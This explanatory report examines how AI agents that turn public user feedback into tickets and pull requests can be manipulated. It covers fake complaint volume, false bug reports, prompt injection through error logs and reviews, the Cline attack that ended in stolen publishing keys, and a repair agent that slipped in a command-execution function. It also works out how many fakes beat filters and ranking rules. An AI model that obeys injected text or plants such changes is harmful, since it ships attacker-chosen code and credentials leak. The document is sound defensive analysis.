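# Adversarial manipulation of agents that turn public user feedback into engineering work

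## How does a user's complaint become a code change?

Traditionally, a person at a software company read each user complaint, decided whether it described a real fault, and wrote it up for an engineer. Some companies now give much of this work to AI *agents*, which are language models that can use tools to do things like query a database, file a report, run a command or edit a file. The agents work within a *feedback pipeline*, a chain of steps that collects user feedback, sorts it, files tasks for engineers and, in some versions, changes the code.

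Much of what these agents read comes from strangers, so anyone who can post feedback can try to steer what the company builds. An attacker could post many fake complaints, submit one plausible false report, or hide instructions to the agent in a review. How far an attack gets depends on what each agent reads, who can write to that source, what the agent may do next, and at which point a person must give approval.

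### From a post to a ticket

PostHog, which sells software for tracking how people use an app, has described its pipeline in unusual detail. It runs the pipeline on its own product and sells it to customers as "self-driving". The pipeline first collects data. PostHog's *The self-improving loop* lists sources that include error tracking, session replays (recordings of what users did on screen), Zendesk support tickets, and entries in the task trackers GitHub Issues and Linear. Outsiders can write to several of these. Customers write the support tickets, and anyone with a free account can open an issue on most public GitHub projects.

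Some agents also collect feedback from public sites that the company doesn't run. Kortix's *How we turn feedback into a roadmap* describes a scheduled agent that reads support threads, a Slack channel, and public reviews in app stores and on G2, a review site for business software. The agent sorts the feedback into themes and keeps one Linear entry per theme up to date, while staff set the priorities. Octolens, a company that monitors social media for mentions of a product, has published two tutorials on turning public posts into engineering tasks. *Auto-Create Linear Issues from Reddit, Twitter & LinkedIn Mentions* explains how to automate the process, and *Turn mentions into Linear issues* shows how to run the same job as a daily agent task, with Hacker News and GitHub as additional sources. Because these are vendor tutorials, they show that the setup takes little effort but not how many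 teams have adopted it.

The pipeline then has to filter out noise. PostHog gives part of this job to *scouts*, scheduled agents that each watch one slice of data. According to PostHog's *What is a Scout?*, a scout's rules are written in plain English in a text file, where an older system would have used code with numeric thresholds. One scout reads online posts about PostHog. Octolens collects the posts and sends them to a Slack channel, which syncs to a database table that the scout queries. The scout can read that data, keep notes for its later runs, and emit a finding.

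When a single account tweeted, without detail, that PostHog was down, this scout held the complaint back. In the same week, several independent accounts complained about the price, and it reported a theme. Its notes list explicit triggers for reporting the complaints it holds. It holds one person's dislike of a sound effect until a second person complains, and general grumbling about a cluttered interface until someone with a large audience joins in or three or more new people do so within a day. An attacker who knew these triggers would know what to fake, and two accounts are easy to get. The damage would be limited, though, because this scout's findings mostly go to people who handle communications or product strategy and seldom lead to code changes.

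PostHog also screens for hostile text. ZenML's *Autonomous PR Generation from Observability Data*, a summary of a PostHog talk, describes a safety classifier as the first step in the pipeline, because some of the sources are open to the public. The worry is *prompt injection*, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. Strangers can sometimes write to a company's error logs, even though these look like internal records. In ZenML's example, a website visitor crafts an error message to make the model publish internal documents.

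The remaining reports are then labeled as bugs, requests or praise, and each is given a severity and assigned to a team. An agent that labels, groups, ranks or routes incoming reports is a *triage agent*. GitHub's *Continuous AI for accessibility* describes the company's use of AI to triage complaints about barriers to disabled users. According to a summary in Endigest, a news digest, 90% of the feedback arrives through a public discussion board, and GitHub's Copilot fills in about 80% of the fields on each complaint, including its severity and the team that should take it. According to a second summary, on daily.dev, staff then review the result, and the average time to resolution fell from 118 days to 45. In PostHog's form for reporting trouble with its agent tools, the person or agent who complains supplies some of the labels, including whether the fault stopped the task from being finished.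 The scout later treats blocked tasks as more serious.

PostHog's *Anatomy of a pull request* illustrates grouping with a composite example of a broken checkout page. Error tracking finds a new exception in 47 sessions, session replays show users repeatedly pressing the confirm button, and two customers tell support they can't complete an order. The pipeline merges all of this into one report.

PostHog first tried to group related items using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other. According to ZenML, the embeddings captured each item's format as well as its subject, so errors clustered with errors and Slack messages with Slack messages, regardless of subject. Now a language model writes queries that describe what each item is about, and the system compares those queries. Each item has a weight, and a report's weight increases as items are added to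 it. Once that weight passes a threshold, the report moves on to investigation. The volume of feedback therefore matters, as it does in older software that ranks complaints from app store reviews.

The ranking depends on more than the number of complaints. The checkout fault gets the second-highest priority because it breaks a central function and affects some paying customers. An agent then reads the codebase and the usage data to confirm that the problem exists. The code is the first thing an agent reads in this process that outsiders can't change without the company's consent.

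After the investigation, a report with too little evidence goes back to collect more, one that calls for a product decision goes to a person, and one that identifies a specific technical fault goes straight to the agent that writes code. According to ZenML, this check is needed because an agent will always try to do something. Given only the complaint that "onboarding is broken", it will change something about onboarding, whether or not that caused the complaint.

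By now the complaint has become a *ticket* (or issue), a recorded task for engineers or coding agents, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. PostHog calls its version a report. Companies differ in how much a person has to do to create one. In Linear's issue tracker (Linear, 2025), a support worker clicks one button, and an agent reads the whole conversation and files any bugs and requests it finds. For recorded customer calls, the same agent files them without a click.

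### From a ticket to a release

A *coding agent* writes the change that a ticket asks for. PostHog's agent copies the code into a sandbox, an isolated computer in the cloud, and writes the fix there together with a test that reproduces the original failure. The agent then opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change that waits for review before it goes into the product. It can't merge the change itself, and it logs every file it reads and every query it runs, according to PostHog's *Self-driving FAQ*.

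Opening the pull request starts *continuous integration* (CI), the automated jobs that build and test code, often with access to passwords and publishing keys. According to ZenML, if a test fails, PostHog's system runs the coding agent again until everything passes. A comment on the pull request also triggers the agent. Strangers can usually comment on a public repository, but ZenML does not say whether their comments trigger it.

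*Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Cash App, a payments service, that tests for a reported fault before trying to fix it. The faults are in an AI assistant and are intermittent, so one clean run proves very little. An agent reads the failing conversation linked from the ticket and writes a synthetic version of it as a test. It runs the test ten times, extending to twenty if the fault appears only once. If the fault never appears, the system stops and leaves the ticket for a person. The company credits the system with more than 40 verified fixes, and the system found that over 100 other reported failures no longer occurred. In a pipeline that takes complaints on trust, each of those reports could have set a coding agent to work on a fault that was no longer there.

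Companies point to review when they want to reassure people. At PostHog, a person reads the report and the change, asks for corrections, and merges or declines. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully people read. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, describes a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which needed human approval. Over half the approvals came without any comment, and reviewers approved 18% of the pull requests in under five minutes.

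Vercel responded by having a language model sort changes by risk and letting an agent approve the low-risk ones. The company later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of 513 that people reviewed. Changes to security, payments or login still need a person. The experiment is decent evidence that light review catches few honest mistakes in styling and documentation, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody makes a harmful change look harmless. To guard against that, Vercel withholds automatic approval from authors it doesn't trust, such as first-time contributors. But when a company's own agent writes a fix in answer to a stranger's complaint, the pull request lists the agent as its author and doesn't name the stranger.

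After the fix is merged and released, PostHog checks whether the fault has stopped and whether the metric the fix was meant to improve has changed, then feeds the results back into the start of the process.

### One complaint on 28 August 2026

The clearest public record of a complaint becoming a code change is a post of 15 September 2026 by Andy Maguire, an engineer at PostHog. The complaint came from an AI agent. PostHog runs a server based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, so that customers' agents can work with their PostHog data. An agent working in one customer's project was trying to add event names to a catalogue before any such events had happened, but the server had a tool for updating entries and none for creating them. The agent worked around this by sending a dummy event for each name and then updating its entry. At 11:28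 UTC, it filed a complaint through PostHog's feedback tool.

About five minutes after the complaint, a scout had checked that no existing report, pull request or assigned issue covered the problem, and had written a report. By about thirteen minutes after the complaint, a pull request was open, with no human involved in between. The underlying function already existed, so the server seemed to need only a tool that called it, but this first version wasn't good enough. Two AI review tools, PostHog's own ReviewHog and OpenAI's Codex, took part in several rounds of revision, and the final version also changed the backend and added tests. Maguire approved it at 14:22 and gave the command to merge at 17:27. It reached production by 18:56, seven and a half hours after the complaint.

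PostHog instructs this scout to look for many reports of the same problem and to compare complaints about the server with the tools' actual error rates before raising them. The scout should write a report only when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

The scout doesn't seem to have applied the first two rules in the August case. Maguire mentions one complaint, and the scout had found no earlier report of the problem, so a single complaint seems to have been enough. Error rates probably couldn't have helped either, because the tool didn't exist and so had no errors to measure. The report did include supporting evidence, but Maguire doesn't say what it was. PostHog calls the confidence bar "a convention rather than a hard gate", and every scout can have its own.

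In a similar earlier case, no person took part until the pull request was reviewed. On 12 June an agent reported that a tool accepted a setting for how often to refresh some data and then ignored it. The tool still returned a success message, so the failures didn't appear in the error rate. PostHog's scout had already flagged the fault two days earlier, based on milder complaints. Because the new complaint came from an agent that had marked its task as blocked, the scout raised the fault again. It gave the finding a confidence of 0.74 and passed on the agent's suggested fix word for word. Another agent then traced the cause in the code, and a coding agent opened a pull request with three new tests.

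The code confirmed both complaints. Anyone who looked could see the missing tool and the ignored setting. Checking the code would probably have exposed a made-up fault, but it would not stop a complaint that describes the code accurately and asks for an unwise remedy.

These complaints came from agents in customers' projects, a channel only slightly more restricted than a public forum because PostHog offers free sign-up.

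### How public the input is, and who has to approve

Grok Bot is a product for building AI "teammates" that carry out tasks in the background. In October 2026 it gained the ability to search and analyse posts on X, where anyone with an account can post. *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can ask it to watch for mentions of a brand or track feedback on a product. The bot then gives a summary to the user who asked. The same product can also handle later steps towards a code change. InfoQ (2026) mentions an internal use in which one bot reproduces a fault in an interface, files a ticket and hands it to a second bot for debugging. Neither source describes a setup in which a post on X starts the debugging, but the product has the parts to build one.

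A support queue is less open, because the writers are customers, or at least people who say they are. SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok Bot, runs two bots on its own queue. IncidentWatch looks for spikes in similar tickets and alerts the staff, and IncidentSweep finds the tickets that belong to an incident and closes them in a batch once a person approves. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 IncidentSweep cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes, with a support engineer reviewing and approving the batch. That is about three seconds per ticket, so the engineer can't have read them all carefully. Approving a batch mostly means approving the rule that selected it. Neither bot writes code, and the worst outcome is a false alarm or a customer who gets the wrong reply. SpaceXSI was stricter when it first gave Grok Bot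 support work, confining the bot to internal notes and requiring human approval for every write action (SpaceXSI, 2026).

*How we built an agent that turns customer feedback into shipped fixes* describes an agent at Brex, a financial technology company. The agent reads Slack channels, Linear, call transcripts, internal documents, and user interviews and surveys. Most of these sources are internal, so a complaint usually goes through an employee, or at least a meeting with one, before it reaches the agent. The agent looks for small improvements, checks that they are still relevant, and opens draft pull requests for a person to review.

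Replit, which lets people build and host apps with AI, has gone furthest in removing people from the process. Its Monitoring Agent starts from an alert that something has broken in a running app, rather than from a complaint. It reads the logs and metrics, finds the cause, and makes and validates a fix. If the owner has switched on automatic publishing, it also deploys the fix and reports afterwards (Cortright, 2026, *Replit Monitoring Agent*). By switching on that setting, the owner approves every later change in advance. An alert is harder to fake than a review because something in the app has to go wrong first, but an attacker could still cause one, since visitors to a public app produce the requests recorded in its logs.

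The companies that read the most public sources have mostly kept a person near the end of the process, and the one that removed the person reads machine data. It is unclear whether they planned it that way. A cautious team can also stop automating much earlier. Langfuse (2026), which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, has an agent read its GitHub issues, support tickets and meeting notes and write a weekly digest for the staff. A fake complaint can mislead someone who reads the digest, but it has no further effect unless that person acts on it.

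### How common this is

Nobody seems to have counted the companies that run such pipelines. The nearest measure is Linear's *How teams build* (2026), which covers 127,000 paying users of its tracker who were active in both January and June 2026. Between those months, the share who had used Linear's AI features in the previous 30 days rose from 12% to 30% among engineers and from 12% to 34% among product staff. These figures exclude AI use outside Linear and count any use of the features, including uses unrelated to user feedback. The share of Linear's customers that lets agents act on complaints must be smaller, possibly much smaller.

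The remaining evidence comes from companies' own accounts, and most of those companies sell the tools. PostHog's product is still in open beta. PostHog's *Self-driving* reports that the company has more than 90 scouts on its own app, and that one customer, a health assistant called Juno, merges roughly 90% of the pull requests it receives this way. The merge rate alone doesn't show whether the proposals are good or Juno's reviewers have got used to approving them.

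## What counts as manipulation, and what would an attacker gain?

An attacker can mislead a feedback pipeline about how many people want something, about what is wrong with the product, or about whose instructions an agent should follow. These attacks need different resources and cause damage at different steps in the pipeline.

### Fake volume, false bug reports and prompt injection

*Fake volume* is one demand posted from many accounts. The attacker needs accounts that look unrelated and complaints that are worded differently, and sellers of fake app reviews will supply both. The attack targets the step that groups and ranks reports, where each extra complaint adds weight to a theme. At best, the attacker gets the demand to the top of the list but doesn't get to choose the code, and a pipeline like PostHog's sends product decisions to a person. Fake volume works best on matters of taste,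 because engineers can't use an error log to check whether users want fewer confirmation screens.

A *false bug report* needs only one account. The attacker has to know the product well enough to describe a believable fault and a harmful fix, which is easier when the source code is public. The report targets both the agent that investigates it and the agent that writes the fix. A single report can get far through this process, as PostHog's August case showed. At best, the attacker gets a chosen weakness into the released product. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) found in experiments that such reports could reliably lead repair agents to make unsafe changes.

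For prompt injection, an attacker needs a place to write that an agent will read, and wording that gets past the model's training and any filter. The text doesn't have to be a believable complaint. Any agent that reads it is a possible target, including a triage agent that sees it before any person does. What the attacker can do depends on that agent's tools. An agent that can only label tickets can at worst mislabel them, but one that runs in continuous integration may have access to the publishing keys, which would let an attacker release code under the company's name while bypassing the rest of the pipeline.

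Attackers can also combine these methods. For example, two extra accounts that "confirm" a false bug report would satisfy a rule that waits for a second complaint.

### What an attacker would want

An attacker's easiest goal is to waste resources. Each false report that gets through leads to an investigation, which takes computing time and a reviewer's attention. Cash App already receives many reports of faults that no longer occur, and an attacker could deliberately file similar ones with almost no effort.

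A competitor might prefer to send a product in the wrong direction. It could use fifty accounts to ask a small accounting app for a chat feature, and the team might spend three months building it. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), discusses a public comment that raised a related possibility, that competitors could buy "review bombs".

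Other attackers would want a protective feature removed. A fraudster who keeps hitting a payment app's withdrawal limit could report it as a bug, or complain about it while posing as many annoyed customers. Honest users complain about such limits too, so the fake complaints would be hard to distinguish from real ones.

An attacker might also want to bury a real complaint. An outsider usually can't delete another person's ticket but can surround it with similar ones, hoping the pipeline will merge them or close them together. A genuine report could easily disappear in a batch like the one SpaceXSI's bot closed with a single approval. Sellers sometimes have a motive to hide complaints too. In November 2026, the fast-fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, without admitting liability, to settle FTC allegations about shipping times, product reviews and other matters. The order forbids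 Shein to suppress negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

The remaining goals are more technical, and fake volume helps little with them. One is to plant a flaw. In an example from *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a coding agent fixed the real bug in its ticket but also added a function that runs whatever command it finds in a setting on the host computer. Another goal is to steal credentials, as in the attack on the coding tool Cline, which began with text in a GitHub issue and ended with stolen publishing keys.

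### When real users organise

A flood of identical complaints can also be sincere. In early May 2024, Sony announced that PC players of *Helldivers 2*, a cooperative shooting game it had published that February, would have to link the game to a PlayStation Network (PSN) account. The requirement would apply to new players from 6 May, and existing players would start seeing login notices on 30 May, according to Dot Esports' *Helldivers 2 PSN controversy explained*. Within hours of the announcement, the game's rating on the PC store Steam fell from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Overwhelmingly Negative". One of the game's community managers encouraged players to change their reviews. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews after the announcement, according to AleksandarK's *Sony Reverses Decision of Mandatory PSN Account for Helldivers 2*.

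The players had a real grievance. Windows Central's *Helldivers 2 update* (2024) reported that the game went off sale in 177 countries with more than 2.6 billion people. Sony didn't offer PSN in many of those countries, so players there had no proper way to comply. Within days, Sony dropped the requirement and told players "we've heard your feedback", as quoted in GameSpot's *PlayStation Cancels Helldivers 2 Mandatory PSN Sign-In Requirement Following Player Uproar*.

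The culture site Inverse called the complaint clear and reasonable, and contrasted the protest with campaigns that punish developers for their political views, such as the one against *The Last of Us Part II*. A passage in Techdirt's *Sony Briefly Snatches 'Helldivers 2' From The Jaws Of Victory* (2024) criticizes Sony for giving in, arguing that yielding to review bombing "continues to legitimize bad actors". That is a fair reason to find out why people are angry before giving them what they want. But a company that ignored every mass complaint would have kept a requirement that some of its customers couldn't meet.

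To tell this protest from an attack, a company could ask whether the complaints are coordinated, whether the people complaining are who they seem to be, whether their claims are true, and whether someone is secretly paying them.

Coordination is a bad test of manipulation. It would flag the *Helldivers 2* players, who coordinated their protest in public with encouragement from the game's staff, but miss a lone attacker who files a false bug report. A company can still treat coordination as a reason to look more closely at a burst of complaints.

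Looking for false identities works better. There is no sign that a few people posed as many to post the 200,000 reviews, though nobody seems to have audited them and some may have come from people who just joined in. This test directly addresses fake volume, but it will miss a real customer who lies about a bug. It shouldn't count ordinary pseudonyms, which plenty of honest bug reporters use.

The players' central claim was also true, since Sony had announced the requirement. Many of them presumably still liked the game, which makes their low ratings look a little insincere. But according to FTC staff guidance, the fake review rule covers lies about what happened when a person used the product, not lies about their opinion of it. By that standard, a protest vote from someone who enjoys the game isn't fake, but a review from someone who falsely claims to have played it is.

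Checking for false claims doesn't catch all manipulation. A sponsor can pay a crowd to repeat a true but trivial complaint, and a prompt injection may consist only of instructions, which are neither true nor false. A false claim can also be an honest mistake, so it counts as manipulation only if the person making it knows it is false.

A test for hidden sponsors would catch the hired crowd and would not flag the *Helldivers 2* case, where the community manager's connection to the game was public. But it would miss attackers who work for themselves, and it is usually impossible to identify a sponsor from the complaint alone.

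The coordination test gives the wrong answer for the Sony protest, and the other three tests get it right but each misses some attacks. A broader test is whether the feedback would still work if the company knew the truth about it. Fake volume stops working when the company learns that one person wrote everything. A false bug report fails when the company learns that the bug is invented or learns the real purpose of the fix, and an injected instruction fails when the agent treats it as a stranger's text. The Sony protest passes this test because it worked even though Sony knew who was complaining and why.

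A company can't use this test to decide what to build. A sincere crowd can be spiteful or wrong, and the company may refuse its demands without calling it fake. The test is also hard to automate, because an agent works from words, accounts and posting times, and a well-made fake protest could look much like the *Helldivers 2* one.

### What the US rule on fake reviews covers

The FTC's rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024, prohibits a business from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A business also may not buy such reviews of its own products if it knows, or should know, that they are false. It may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, including negative reviews of a rival. The rule also covers undisclosed reviews by insiders, company-controlled review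 sites presented as independent, the suppression of reviews, and fake followers.

Organised customers face little risk under the FTC's fake-review rule. According to the FTC staff, ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they say in reviews, but brokers and individuals in the business of selling fake reviews can. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) lists the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. To obtain penalties, the FTC has to show that the business knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. Victims can't sue under the rule, so a company flooded with fake complaints would have to persuade the FTC to act or rely on some other law.

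By late December 2025, the agency had sent only ten warning letters and alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). The case involved testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company.

In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews by employees and vendors, offering free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and using bots to pose as real users on social media. According to the FTC, the final order imposed a $4 million judgment, part of which is suspended once the company and its two principals pay $750,000.

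On 11 May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business with no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports allegations that the owner, employees and relatives wrote glowing reviews and that the business bought more. In October, the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which sells help to victims of sextortion, partly over "deceptive review practices" (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026).

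These cases are about sellers trying to look better to shoppers. None of them involves fake complaints meant to change what another company builds.

Whether the rule could cover such complaints depends mostly on where they appear. It defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site, or part of a site, dedicated to receiving and displaying such evaluations. That includes app stores and review sites such as G2, which some feedback agents read. A business could break the rule by posting fake reviews there, even if it only wanted to steer a rival's roadmap through the rival's agent. But the rule doesn't require the sites to check the reviews they host, so a company can't assume that anyone has screened them before its agent reads them.

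Private support tickets and feedback forms fall outside the definition. A trade association asked the FTC to drop the word "published", but the FTC refused, reasoning that an unpublished review doesn't in itself deceive consumers. The agency also excluded ordinary statements on sites such as Reddit, though a post there may count as a testimonial if an advertiser paid for it. By the same reasoning, the rule probably doesn't cover most posts on X or issues on GitHub, because those pages aren't meant to display customer reviews. Hiding an instruction to an agent in an app store review wouldn't in itself break the rule, because the rule concerns whether a review misrepresents the reviewer or their experience.

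PostHog's scout holds back some grumbling until a person with a large audience joins in. A business that bought fake followers to pass as such a person could also violate the ban on fake followers, because the ban covers buyers who knowingly misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, even if no review is published.

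## How many fake complaints does it take to change a team's priorities?

The number depends on how the pipeline ranks complaints. If it counts them, an attacker might need dozens of posts a week to get an invented topic near the top, but only a handful to push a minor real complaint over a threshold. Other rules give the count little weight, and under some of them one well-worded post can set a priority. Nobody seems to have measured this on a pipeline that files tickets. The best available evidence comes from published ranking formulas and from experiments in which language models rank products after reading doctored reviews.

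### From raw reviews to a ranked list

*App review mining* is the use of software to extract bug reports, feature requests and priorities from app store reviews. *AR-Miner* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2014) described an early system that did all of this. Facebook's Android app was then receiving more than 2,000 reviews a day. Chen, Lin and colleagues labeled review sentences from four apps and found that only about 35% contained anything a developer could use.

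AR-Miner splits reviews into sentences, and a classifier discards the ones that don't help developers, such as pure praise. The classifier's F-measure ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across the four apps. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of kept sentences that were useful) with recall (the share of useful sentences that were kept). The figures slightly overstate the classifier's typical performance, because the researchers trained it 50 times for each app and reported the best run.

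A topic model then groups the remaining sentences. It finds words that tend to appear together and treats each sentence as a mixture of topics, so "Just add emojis and more themes" counts half towards emojis and half towards themes. Grouping was less accurate than filtering. The researchers had labeled one topic per app by hand, and the F-measure on those topics ranged from 0.42 (complaints about lag in the game Temple Run 2) to 0.66 (requests for themes in the SwiftKey keyboard).

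Finally, AR-Miner scores each group on size, trend over time and average rating, with lower ratings scoring higher. It adds the three scores using weights the team can change.

Later systems used different ranking methods. *Listening to the Crowd for the Release Planning of Mobile Apps* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2017) describes CLAP, a tool that groups reviews reporting the same bug or making the same request, then uses a trained classifier to mark each group as high or low priority. Another method, ReFeed, uses feedback to score each possible change on a list the team has already written. *Enhancing User-Feedback Driven Requirements Prioritization* (Chattopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends ReFeed by grouping related changes before scoring them. This version did better than the original on 94 prioritization problems from four real applications.

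Language models have mostly improved the matching of texts that describe the same thing in different words. *Automatically Augmenting GitHub Issues with Informative User Reviews* (Pilone, Raglianti et al., 2025) used one to attach app store reviews to existing GitHub issues. It embedded 37,807 issues and 752,675 reviews from 19 open-source Android apps and retrieved the five most similar reviews for each issue. Human raters checked the results for 400 issues and found that 88% of the reviews with a similarity score above 85% were closely related to the issue. Few of the retrieved reviews added anything new, though, and the raters agreed that only 69 of the 2,000 they read were informative. With the cutoff that best balanced precision and recall for informative reviews, the F-measure was 0.2, and the method found matches for 8% of all issues.

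Models can also write the ticket text. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) tested three older models on turning app reviews into user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants. The models often produced overlapping stories from similar reviews.

None of these evaluations appears to have included hostile input. In *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, Martens and Maalej (2019) noted the same gap in earlier work on review mining and warned that competitors could waste developers' time by reporting false issues. AR-Miner's filter doesn't address this, because it removes useless reviews, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from spam. The filter may even help a careful attacker, because it discards an honest user's "It doesn't work" as too vague but keeps a detailed complaint about a fault that doesn't exist.

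### Fifty fakes in a simple count

Suppose a pipeline opens a ticket once it has 20 similar complaints in a week, and ranks tickets by the number of complaints. In one week, five genuine topics draw 120, 60, 40, 25 and 15 complaints, so the first four get tickets. An attacker then posts 50 complaints about an invented topic, which gets a ticket and ranks third, ahead of the genuine topic with 40. Most of the 43 fake review providers that Martens and Maalej identified sold reviews for money, and 50 was one of the package sizes on offer.

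An attacker needs fewer fakes to boost a real complaint that happens to suit them than to invent one. Five fakes would get a ticket opened for the topic with 15 complaints, and 16 would move the topic with 25 into third place. Most of the posts in either group would still be genuine, so a person who checked a few might find nothing wrong.

A filter for fake posts raises the price. If it catches each fake with probability *r*, independently of the others, a share 1 − *r* gets through. An attacker who wants *T* surviving posts must therefore submit, on average,

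*T* / (1 − *r*)

posts.

| Share of fakes caught (*r*) | Posts needed for 20 survivors | Posts needed for 50 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

At *r* = 0.9, the attacker needs an average of 200 posts to get 20 through and reach the ticket threshold, and 500 to get through the 50 that put the invented topic in third place. Just beating the topic with 40 complaints would take an average of 410. With exactly 200 posts, the attacker has only slightly better than even odds of reaching the ticket threshold, and would need about 275 for a 95% chance.

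Small improvements to an already good filter greatly increase the number of fake complaints an attacker needs. Raising the share of fakes caught from 90% to 99% multiplies that number by ten, while going from no filter to one that catches half only doubles it. But a stricter filter will usually discard more genuine complaints too. In the example, the topic with 25 complaints loses its ticket if the filter wrongly removes six of them.

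The formula fails if the filter can catch the campaign as a group. If fifty accounts were created on the same afternoon, the filter may link them and remove all their posts together. Suppose the filter has a 90% chance of catching a whole campaign. An attacker who submits 200 posts will still get 20 through on average, but now there is a one in ten chance that all 200 get through, and otherwise none do. Submitting 200 posts is no more likely to produce a ticket than submitting 20, since either campaign succeeds one time in ten. The larger one is probably worse, because it leaves more of a pattern to find. Extra money would be better spent on making the accounts look unrelated.

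The assumption of independence can also fail in the attacker's favor. If an attacker finds a writing style that the filter never flags, 20 posts in that style are enough, whatever the filter's average catch rate. The worry is realistic, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor software could tell model-written product reviews from real ones.

### What other ranking rules reward

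Many rankings combine the number of complaints with another factor. AR-Miner adds the inverse of a group's average rating, so a group of one-star reviews scores 1 on this factor and a group that averages three stars scores a third. In a demonstration on SwiftKey reviews, Chen and colleagues weighted volume at 0.85 and rating at 0.15.

Those weights would move the invented topic up to second place in the example, assuming that the genuine complaints average three stars and that each topic's volume is measured as a fraction of the largest topic's 120 complaints. Fifty one-star fakes would score 0.85 × 50/120 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.504, while the genuine topic with 60 complaints would score 0.85 × 60/120 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.475. Reaching third place would take only 26 fakes, compared with 41 under a plain count, and giving each fake one star takes the attacker no extra effort.

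A rule that rewards recent growth can be even easier to exploit. AR-Miner's trend score gives more weight to a topic's share of the reviews in later periods. Over four weeks, a topic with a steady share scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. An invented topic that appears only in the fourth week scores the maximum of 4, whether it has one complaint or fifty. The rule is useful because a sudden jump often means that an update has broken something, but a burst of fake complaints produces the same jump. The effect on the overall ranking depends on how much weight the trend score gets, and it got none in the SwiftKey demonstration.

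AR-Miner also ranks the reviews within each group. It merges near-duplicates and gives the merged review the lowest rating and the latest date among them. A single new one-star copy could therefore move an old, fairly mild complaint to the top of its group.

ReFeed uses an average, so extra posts help only if they score higher than the existing ones. In the version that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe, the priority of a proposed change with *n* linked messages is

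*P* = (1/*n*) × Σ [similarity × (negative sentiment + positive sentiment + request score)]

where similarity measures how closely a message matches the text of the proposal, and the request score measures how far it reads as a request for a feature. A proposal with no linked feedback gets a priority of 0. A single emotional post that closely follows its wording would raise it above a proposal with hundreds of milder complaints, and a thousand more such posts would add nothing. The attacker would have to guess what is on the team's list, though, because ReFeed can only reorder changes that the team has already proposed.

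Chattopadhyay and colleagues also mention RADIATION, a tool that recommends parts of an app's interface to remove, based on the number, ratings and sentiment of its reviews. Such a tool would suit an attacker who wants a confirmation screen removed.

The method that Pilone and colleagues developed chooses five reviews to go with each issue rather than ranking the issues. Open-source projects usually publish their issues, so an attacker could copy an issue's wording into five fake reviews and perhaps fill all five places. Fake reviews might also revive an issue the team has dropped. In a case study of the Brave browser, the developers had closed a crash report as stale, but a review from four months later suggested that the crash was still happening. That review was presumably honest, but a fake one could have had the same effect. The researchers suggest that a fully automated version could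 add the reviews to the issue itself, where a coding agent might read them.

One test suggests that wording strongly steers this kind of matching. The developers of DeeperMatcher, a similar tool, forged reviews of different lengths to test its accuracy. *Multilingual Crowd-Based Requirements Engineering Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they couldn't write a review containing both "audio" and "cuts off" without the tool suggesting the issue "Audio cuts off on Android". They were looking for ordinary errors, but an attacker could use the same behavior.

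### What happens when a language model reads planted reviews

Some triage agents use a language model that reads the complaints and judges which ones matter, instead of ranking them with a formula. What influences the model's judgment can be found only by experiment.

In the closest experiment, *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) had language models rank products after reading their reviews. The researchers collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products in 20 categories from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. For each category, a model ranked about 50 products using the genuine reviews. The researchers then added text to some of the last-place product's reviews, leaving the original wording intact. In the stronger of their two attacks, a language model wrote the added text, which made false claims about features that buyers in that category care about.

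The table shows how many places the product rose with no defense and with Sieve, a defense that counts each distinct claim only once.

| Share of reviews altered | GPT-5.5, no defense | GPT-5.5, Sieve | Qwen3.5, no defense | Qwen3.5, Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

Adding a warning about manipulation to the model's prompt barely helped. GPT-5.5 still moved the product up 37 places when every review was altered. The weaker attack added only empty praise, such as "everyone around me loves it", and the product rose steadily as more of its reviews included such praise. The models seem to have treated repetition as evidence even when the repeated praise contained no information about the product.

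Sieve removes empty praise and merges claims that mean the same thing, so a hundred reviews praising the battery have no more influence than one. An attacker therefore gains little by repeating a claim, but Sieve doesn't check whether the claim is true. Most of the rise that remained under Sieve had already happened when only a fifth of the reviews were altered.

A feedback pipeline couldn't simply copy this defense, because the team also wants to know how many people have a problem. A rule that counts each distinct complaint once would give a lone attacker the same weight as 120 customers. The pipeline might do better to merge matching claims and count the separate accounts behind each one, but an attacker could then inflate the count with fake accounts.

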